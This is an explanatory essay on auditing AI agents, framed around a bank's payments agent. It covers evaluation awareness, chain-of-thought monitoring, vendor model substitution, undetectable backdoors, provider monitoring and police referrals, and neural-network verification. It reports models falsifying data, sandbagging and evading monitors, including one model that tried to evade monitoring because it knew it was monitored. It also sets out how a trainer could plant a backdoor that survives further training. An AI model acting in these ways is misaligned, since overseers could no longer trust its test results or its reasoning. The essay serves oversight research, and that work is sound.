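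Qwen's compliance rate, averaged prompt by prompt, was 57.3% when its reasoning mentioned a possible test of ability and 25.2% when it mentioned a possible test of safety. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 percentage points when the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of tests. This correlation doesn't establish that suspicion of a safety test causes refusal, because reasoning already heading towards a refusal may be more likely to mention such a test. Zhuang and Aranguri tested for causation by inserting sentences of each kind into the reasoning. This shifted compliance, but the paper describes the direction of the shift inconsistently, so the experiment is weak support for either explanation.

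If the correlation does reflect a cause, the bank should care what the agent thinks a test is for. An agent that believes a suspicious invoice is a test of its bookkeeping might pay it to show that it can, while one that suspects a test of its caution might withhold payment.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But models can also mistake real situations for tests. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models mistakenly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their assignments. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify real conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of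 them as evaluations. An agent that misclassified invoices at the same rate would treat more than 1,000 of the bank's 20,000 daily payments as tests.

These doubts already limit what low rates of misbehaviour can show about the most capable models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of the model's alignment or misalignment, because Astra so often showed this awareness and testing lasted only three days. That conclusion seems right, despite the large apparent improvement over Sol.

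### Making the test harder to recognise

More realistic simulations help, but they are difficult to build for agents, whose work depends on replies from other software. OpenAI uses a second model to imitate that software. In early attempts, a judging model shown a simulated run beside a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, by giving the second model the original files, records of earlier replies and read-only access to live sources.

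The figure for Astra was lower, at 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. This is some evidence that Astra did not behave better only because it suspected a test, although the exclusion misses any suspicions the model did not write down.

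Tests built from real transcripts work best for ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of conventional tests. The method may work less well with transcripts from another company's model. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the scores after they replaced as many as nine of the last messages in a conversation.

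Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's private traffic. OpenAI's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used a public collection of chats, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The bank is better placed than most outsiders because it can replay its own past invoices and emails, though this somewhat reduces the privacy of the people named in them.

Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Nayan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several open models. When they reworded the prompts, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the classifier still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98. An auditor with this tool might notice that a model is treating something as a test even when its answers don't show it.

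Results from changing the internal signal are harder to interpret than results from reading it. Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards treating prompts as tests or as real use, and this shifted its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 points in either direction. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. But the model became safer when pushed towards "real use", whereas a model that behaves well only when tested would be expected to become less safe.

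Zhuang and Aranguri found that pushing Qwen3-32B away from evaluation awareness also changed the mix of suspicions that remained. Suspicions of an ability test fell from 28.9% to 18.7% of the total, while suspicions of a safety test fell only from 43.9% to 37.7%. A developer that reports suppressing most evaluation awareness may therefore have left much of the model's suspicion of safety tests, which is the part that matters for safety. Both techniques also need access to the weights, which the bank's vendor keeps secret, so an auditor would have to apply them for the bank.

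### Reading the model's reasoning

Several of these results depend on the chain of thought, the working notes that many current models write before they answer. The notes can reveal a motive that actions leave unclear. If an agent pays the wrong account, the ledger will not show whether it misread a digit or chose that account deliberately, but the notes might. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the score alone does not show whether the model was capable of doing better. In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that were given only actions.

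Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while the model needs to write out its reasoning and does so candidly. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

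The system card describes a test of that control, in which OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

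Under ordinary conditions, most of the decline came from shorter notes, some of them empty. Astra can also do more without writing any notes. On a few tests, even its long notes were misleading, because they made an answer look independently reasoned when a change made by the testers had influenced it.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the internal monitors catching it. Almost nothing was missed by a monitor that had access to both the model's notes and its actions, and that OpenAI had set to catch as much as possible even if this meant more false alarms.

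OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. These are good reasons not to conclude that Astra was secretly plotting. But OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol had not done. The company expects that if the decline continues in future models, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

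The bank should therefore treat a note in which the agent plans to split a payment to stay under the ceiling as strong evidence of a problem, but a clean set of notes as only weak evidence that there is none. The same applies to evaluation awareness. If models write down less of their reasoning, they may record fewer suspicions that they are being tested even if they have just as many.

### When the auditor sees a different model

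Even a perfect test is useless to the bank if the auditor ran it on a different model. A vendor could pass the audit with an expensive, careful model and then run the bank's invoices through a cheaper one. The vendor could also recognise the auditor's account and send only the auditor's requests to the better model. More test questions would not help the auditor, because none of them would reach the model the bank uses.

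The bank can look for a switch by mixing invoices with known answers into its daily work. Suppose the audited model gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong and the cheaper model gets three wrong. Over 10,000 invoices, the bank would expect about 10 errors from the audited model and 30 from the cheaper one, which is a clear difference. But if the vendor uses the cheaper model for only 1% of requests, the overall rate rises from 1 to 1.02 errors per 1,000. The bank would need around 10 million test invoices to notice, or well over a year's worth at its current volume. A switch this small saves the vendor little money, but it would be enough for an insider who wanted to redirect a few large payments.

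Tested and released versions of a system can also differ without any deceit. Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. The security company Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards switched on, while OpenAI ran many of its own alignment tests without the safeguards that surround the released product. Where the system card compares Astra with older models, the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI originally released. OpenAI discloses all of this, but a bank that reads the card still has to take OpenAI's word for how closely each tested version matches the one that answers its requests.

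### A trigger that no test contains

Even if the deployed model is the one that was audited, it may contain a backdoor that its trainer hid there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, it could make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, to get the decision it wants. It could then sell this service to applicants.

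In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The dishonest trainer produces a different classifier, h, and a key. Anyone with the key can easily take any input x and find a nearby input x′ that h puts in the opposite category. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier. Efficient here means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out methods such as trying every possible key.

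A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an examiner who can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot look inside the model, has no feasible way to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient examiner could find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so testing any feasible number of additional invoices would not reveal the backdoor.

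White-box undetectability is much stronger because it holds even against an examiner who has the training data and the full description of the model, including its weights. The proof of this stronger property covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer between input and output.

- The first kind uses a method called random Fourier features, in which the hidden layer applies cosine functions with random settings. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers make similar assumptions.
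- The second kind has a hidden layer of random ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. The support for this comes from the presumed average-case hardness of finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

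Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the extensive further training that networks usually get after random initialization. They have not proved that anyone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from an examiner who has its weights.

The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces backdoors or that any model now in use contains one. It does refute the argument, which the vendor might make, that there cannot be a backdoor because thorough testing has found none.

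The bank could try to disable a possible backdoor without finding it, but this may not work. It could train the model a little further on its own data, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can build a black-box backdoor that survives this. The bank could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works if the trigger is small compared with the noise, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. Adding noise also suits numerical measurements better than invoices, because changing one digit of an account number can turn it into someone else's.

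### What a proof about process could remove

Cryptography handles model substitution better than it handles the other failures. A proof that the audited weights produced a given payment instruction shows that the vendor did not switch models for that instruction. If the ledger refuses every instruction that arrives without such a proof, the vendor cannot switch models selectively. An attested audit could do much the same for a bank that trusts the maker of the chip.

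A proof of honest training would help against planted triggers, but it has to cover the random numbers used in training, because in the white-box result the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. These remedies assume that the parties have agreed on a standard training procedure. The bank is leasing an agent because it lacks the expertise to specify one, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work. A trigger that someone had hidden in the agreed data would also survive, because a proof that the vendor used those data does not show that they were harmless.

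Evaluation awareness would remain a problem even with proof that a model's weights had not changed. The same model can treat an invoice that looks like a test differently from one that doesn't, and the proof would be valid in both cases.

The vendor could narrow the gap between test and use by proving or attesting that the agent is running with the same instructions and software as in the test. The bank would then find out if the instruction to ask before paying was missing. But no proof about the vendor's process can establish that next year's invoices or frauds will resemble those in the test.

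## What does monitoring cost in privacy?

Monitoring a language model usually means reading what people write to it, including messages about their salaries, illnesses and marriages, because whether an output is alarming often depends on the conversation. A list of a school's opening hours is harmless in most conversations but alarming in one about revenge. Similarly, a clerk who checks the agent's payments has to read the invoices too, because a payment looks wrong only when compared with the request that led to it.

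The bank monitors its agent to catch the agent's mistakes. The company that runs the underlying model also monitors for customers who misuse it. Both kinds of monitoring rely on the same records, so a conversation stored to check on the model can become evidence against the user who had it.

### From a message to the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may report it to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the steps in more detail.

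Software first scans the conversations using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known forbidden material. When the software flags a conversation or an account, trained staff read it in the context of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If OpenAI then concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

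Reading in context protects some users, since a murder scene is less alarming when the reviewer can see that it belongs to a novel. But the reviewer also sees far more than the sentence that triggered the alert. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police, so an innocent user might not learn of one until the police arrive.

Anthropic has a similar process for the business data it stores. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

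Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* notes that the company's report on government requests defines emergencies more narrowly, as involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse might meet the first standard but not the second.

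OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

### Why providers want to keep conversations

A provider that scans each message as it arrives and then deletes it can miss misuse that shows only across many messages. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each variation may look like a single odd question unless it is seen with the rest of the series. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave another example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then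 about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

Many business customers had chosen zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep their prompts and outputs after processing a request. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option by default for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. It now keeps these models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days on every platform, then deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, three versions of Claude Mythos and three of Claude Fable. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos but with extra safeguards.

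The rule did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected customers with zero data retention, the organisations that had been most careful with their data, though they could keep that arrangement on older models. Anthropic expected them to dislike the rule, and wrote in a risk report quoted by Axios that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

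Anthropic also accepts that some organisations cannot easily let it hold their data because of privacy or regulatory obligations. If the vendor built the payments agent on Claude Fable, then at 20,000 invoices a day, Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model would hold about 600,000 of the bank's invoices at any time. If the bank had promised its clients that no outside company would store their records, it would have to break the promise or settle for an older model.

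Anthropic has offered some eligible customers an exemption for their internal applications until those customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the stored data on infrastructure the customer controls. The exemption somewhat weakens the argument that safety requires Anthropic to hold the data itself, although the company may have other reasons to trust the customers it exempts. OpenAI is testing a rival system called Private Safety Processing.

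### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then shot and killed six people at a school before killing herself (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Canadian police said about 25 people were injured (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

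OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that human reviewers had examined the account and OpenAI had banned it. The company did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The killer also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

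OpenAI admits all of this, but other claims are still allegations. Survivors, victims' relatives, the provincial government and the local school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges the company's leaders rejected such a recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

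In November, OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits. They argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover conversations with chatbots, and that they had no duty to warn the police. California law can require licensed psychotherapists to protect people a patient threatens, but OpenAI and Altman said they were not licensed psychotherapists. They also said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The request was pending as of 20 November 2026. On 17 December, the judge was due to hear a separate request to move the cases to British Columbia.

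The shooting offers limited support for more monitoring, because OpenAI's software found the account and its staff read it. The plaintiffs object to the decision that followed. With a lower threshold for referral, police might have visited the killer in June, but nobody can know whether that would have prevented an attack eight months later. The second account is better evidence for keeping data, because a provider can recognise a returning banned user only if it has kept some information about them.

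### Arrests after a referral

In a contrasting case in Lee County, Florida, a user of Anthropic's Claude allegedly wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's reviewers reported the conversation to the police, who arrested a woman at her home. Tom's Hardware found court records of a felony charge, dated 30 September, of making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. She was due to answer the charge at an arraignment on 2 November. The arrest does not show that she intended to act on the words.

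She described the conversation as a diary. The Florida law covers threats that someone sends, posts or transmits in a way that lets another person view them. It would presumably not cover a notebook kept in a drawer. If a court decides that it does cover a chat with Claude, perhaps because Anthropic's staff can read it, monitoring will have helped to turn private writing into a crime.

Another Florida case supports referral better because there was evidence besides the chats. In March 2026, a man began telling ChatGPT about a recent break-up, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman and found that he had been harassing her directly and that she had kept screenshots. He pleaded guilty to three felonies on 13 August and received eight years'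 probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage.

In a third referral, also in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic notified the police, but he was not arrested or charged. These few cases can't show how often referrals are right, because arrests make the news much more often than police visits to harmless people.

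### A million false alarms

More serious threats are usually rarer, and when a threat is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider scans a billion conversations, of which 1,000 contain a real threat of violence. Its software detects 99% of the real threats (990) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations (about a million).

| | Real threats | Harmless conversations |
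|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 999,000,000 |

About one alert in 1,000 is real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alerts to be real. The provider could require stronger signs before it flags anything, but it would then miss more real threats.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, a million alerts take about 83,000 hours, or about a year's work for 45 people. Those reviewers would read roughly a million conversations by users who had threatened nobody. Software that looks for signs of violence will tend to flag people writing about rage, fear or abuse, which they may have told no one else about.

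Human review reduces false referrals but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the reviewers are also right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the software's. They would refer 980 real threats and about 10,000 harmless users to the police.

OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in a quarter, which suggests that it is far more selective than this imaginary provider. But a low total could mean careful judgement or many missed threats, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing how many conversations OpenAI's staff read, how many alerts they dismissed and what the police found.

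A mistaken referral to the police can do serious harm. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, collects objections from the days after OpenAI announced its policy in 2025. Many readers feared that armed officers with little training in calming people down would make a mental-health crisis worse. Al-Sibai also warned of swatting, in which someone impersonates a victim and makes violent threats to make the police raid the victim's home. Better threat detection would not prevent this, because the threat in the chat would look real.

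Better software can still spare many people from review. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that in early tests the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. The share of flagged images that were abusive therefore roughly doubled. A similar gain is probably harder with threats, because an abusive image is itself the offence, whereas a violent sentence may be a joke, a lyric or a plan.

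The bank's own monitoring is much less intrusive for each problem it finds, because ordinary mistakes are common. Suppose 20 of its 20,000 daily invoices lead to wrong payments. A detector with the same error rates would flag nearly all 20, plus about 20 correct payments. A clerk would then have to read about 40 invoices, or about two for each mistake found.

### What can happen to stored conversations

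Stored conversations can also be stolen, even if no reviewer ever opens them. Under a 30-day rule, a thief who broke into a provider's servers could take about a month of the bank's invoices, plus anything flagged or kept for legal reasons. Indefinite storage would expose years of invoices. Customer-controlled encryption keys, which Anthropic offers to eligible organisations, reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the data must be readable at some point for anyone to analyse them.

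Courts and governments can also demand stored data. In a lawsuit, each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI wants the court to keep the killer's full account history sealed, arguing that publication could affect the police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages and 29,000 messages, and Infobae reports that they proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. The publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* has also asked the court to open the records. The public has a strong interest in what OpenAI knew, but the private messages are likely to mention living people too.

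Government requests to OpenAI are growing quickly, though from a low level. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for account content in the second half of 2025, 62 of which led to disclosure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. These figures exclude demands from private litigants. For example, a supplier suing the bank over an unpaid invoice might seek the agent's records from the bank or the vendor, and those records could include confidential dealings with the supplier's competitors.

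A provider may also find new uses for data it already has. In May 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it trained its early ChatGPT models. Many users did not know the company was using their data for training, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Although the finding concerned training, not safety monitoring, it is a good reason to ask for written limits on how a provider may use monitoring records. Business Today describes a different use, in which contractors checking the quality of Microsoft Copilot's image editor could see users' prompts and uploaded photographs, some of them sexual.

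Monitoring can grow. Al-Sibai's critics predicted in 2025 that public and government pressure would widen OpenAI's grounds for referral. The company did loosen its criteria, and after the shooting it promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its referral protocol further. The families suing OpenAI, however, think that its criteria were too strict. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation, called the 2025 policy a predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did. A company that faces lawsuits for failing to report users, but few for reporting them needlessly, has a clear incentive to report too much.

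Many of the people in the records never agreed to be monitored. The Florida man's messages to ChatGPT described his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went, so police officers read about her life as well as his. This probably helped to protect her. Agents expose many more people because they read whole files instead of a few typed sentences. The bank's invoices contain the names of suppliers' bookkeepers, and an invoice from a clinic might show which employee had treatment and for what. None of these people has a contract with the model's provider, and most have no way of knowing that it has their details.

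Finally, people may decide not to write something if they know a stranger might read it. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted by Al-Sibai, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often have to write about crimes. Someone with violent thoughts who wants help might also stay silent, which would make other people less safe. In 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police because ChatGPT conversations are unusually private. It is hard to measure how often people censor themselves in this way, because unwritten messages leave no record. Angry posts about a policy do not show that the people posting have changed what they type. A convincing study would have to compare users who had learned about the monitoring with similar users who had not.

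### When the costs may be worth paying

Defenders of monitoring argue that a small intrusion on many people is justified if it prevents grave harm to a few. Whether this is true depends heavily on how many threats would have become attacks. In the hypothetical above, suppose that one in ten of the 990 detected threats would have led to a death, and that the police stop every one. The provider would save about 99 lives, with around 10,000 needless readings per life saved. Many people would accept that. If only one threat in 1,000 would have led to a death, there would be about a million needless readings per life saved, and the harm from mistaken police visits could outweigh the benefit.

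Nobody has good figures for either quantity. The Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, considered more than 30 cases in which attackers had reportedly used AI tools, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. These cases are evidence that dangerous people use chatbots, but not that monitoring would have stopped them.

The argument is stronger for attacks on computer systems that are carried out over many requests. A provider can detect the pattern only if it keeps some record of earlier requests, and it can often respond by blocking the account, which harms an innocent user far less than a police visit. This supports keeping data for a short time, but leaves open who should hold the data and whether a person needs to read them.

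The providers attach conditions to their case for monitoring. Anthropic's main conditions are limited access, a log of each time someone reads the data, and automatic deletion. OpenAI's include contextual review by trained staff, help from mental-health experts in difficult cases, and referral only when the risk to others is imminent and credible. These limits are sensible, and a bank could write several of them into its contract. It should also ask for notice when someone reads its records, unless the law forbids it, and for a ban on using those records to train models.

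Most of these conditions are still promises that outsiders cannot easily check. OpenAI has told the Canadian government that it will work towards transparency about its referrals, and it plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. As part of an investigation, British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

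## What can be proved about a neural network from its weights?

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can check some claims about it by calculation. The weights determine what the network computes for every input, including inputs nobody has tried, so a proof can cover infinitely many cases.

Such a proof needs a specification that gives a set of inputs, called a region, and a property that the output should have. A region might be all invoices within 10% of the purchase order. A verification tool then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region.

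### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the payments agent includes a tiny network that decides whether an invoice matches its purchase order. Its first input, x1, is the invoice's amount divided by the order's. Its second, x2, is the change in the exchange rate since the order, so 0.1 means a rise of 10%. The network computes

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.3

and accepts the match if y is positive. ReLU, as before, sets negative numbers to zero.

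The bank wants the network to accept every invoice within 10% of the order if the exchange rate has moved by no more than 10%. The region is therefore x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1]. Testers could try a million points in this square and still leave gaps between them.

The simplest way to cover the whole square is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain it. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 lie in [0.8, 1.2], and ReLU changes neither. The difference between two numbers in that range is between −0.4 and 0.4, so y lies in [−0.1, 0.7]. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove that y is positive.

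The range is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms contain the same x1. For y to reach −0.1, x1 would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second. A better method keeps track of how each term depends on the inputs. Since both terms are positive throughout the region, ReLU has no effect, and

y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2·x2.

The x1 cancels out, y lies in [0.1, 0.5], and the property holds for every point in the square.

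### Relaxation and branch-and-bound

That calculation was easy because neither ReLU received a negative number. Suppose the bank also wants the network to accept part deliveries, so that x1 lies in [0, 0.3] while the range for x2 stays the same. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 now lie in [−0.1, 0.4], so each ReLU outputs zero for some inputs and returns others unchanged. Interval arithmetic again gives [−0.1, 0.7].

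A tool can deal with the bend in ReLU by relaxation, which replaces the function with straight lines that bound it from above and below. ReLU(z) is never less than z. For z between −0.1 and 0.4, it is also never more than 0.8·(z + 0.1), the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Using the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second gives

y ≥ (x1 − x2) − 0.8·(x1 + x2 + 0.1) + 0.3 = 0.2·x1 − 1.8·x2 + 0.22.

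The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.04, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.1, so y is positive for part deliveries too.

The true minimum of y is 0.1, so the relaxation has lost some precision. If the bank wanted y to be at least 0.05 as a safety margin, this relaxation would fail to prove this bound, even though it is true. Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the region into cases, proving what it can, and splitting the rest again. Here one split is enough. Where x1 + x2 is zero or more, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so y is at least 0.3 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.1. Where x1 + x2 is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y is at least 0.3.

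A tool can also split the range of inputs. In the original square, cutting the range of x1 in half raises interval arithmetic's lower limit from −0.1 to 0. Cutting each half in two raises the limit to 0.05, which proves the property without any algebra but takes four calculations instead of one.

Relaxation without branching is sound, but it may fail to prove a true property. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call such methods incomplete in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Complete methods always find a proof or a counterexample given enough time, but they scale badly to large networks.

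### Why the number of cases explodes

Each ReLU that can go either way may double the number of cases, so 40 of them could produce more than a trillion. Good tools avoid most of these cases, but computer scientists don't expect anyone to find a method that is always fast. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with a bounded region and a simple linear property. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that could always find one quickly, or show that none exists, would also quickly solve a huge number of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades.

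*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set whose designer turned logic puzzles into ReLU networks. Solving each puzzle means determining whether some combination of up to 100 yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. The network has one input per variable. One half of the network checks whether the conditions hold, and the other half rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can verify the network can solve the puzzle.

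NP-completeness is a statement about the hardest cases. A particular network may be easy, as the invoice matcher was.

### What verification tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 553 networks and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the networks and properties vary widely. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scores zero if it fails to answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

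| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate holds in every state within set limits | about 90 seconds |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the turn advice | about 2 minutes |
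| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a tiny change to every input value | 100 seconds |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average |

α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team based at the University of Illinois, won the competition in 2025 and 2026. It combines relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. In the main track in 2025, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others, with no wrong answers recorded. Some of the aircraft problems originally took days or never finished, but the organisers now allow about two minutes for each.

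SobolBox, another 2025 entrant, uses a method more like testing. It samples inputs to search for the network's most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers marked 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

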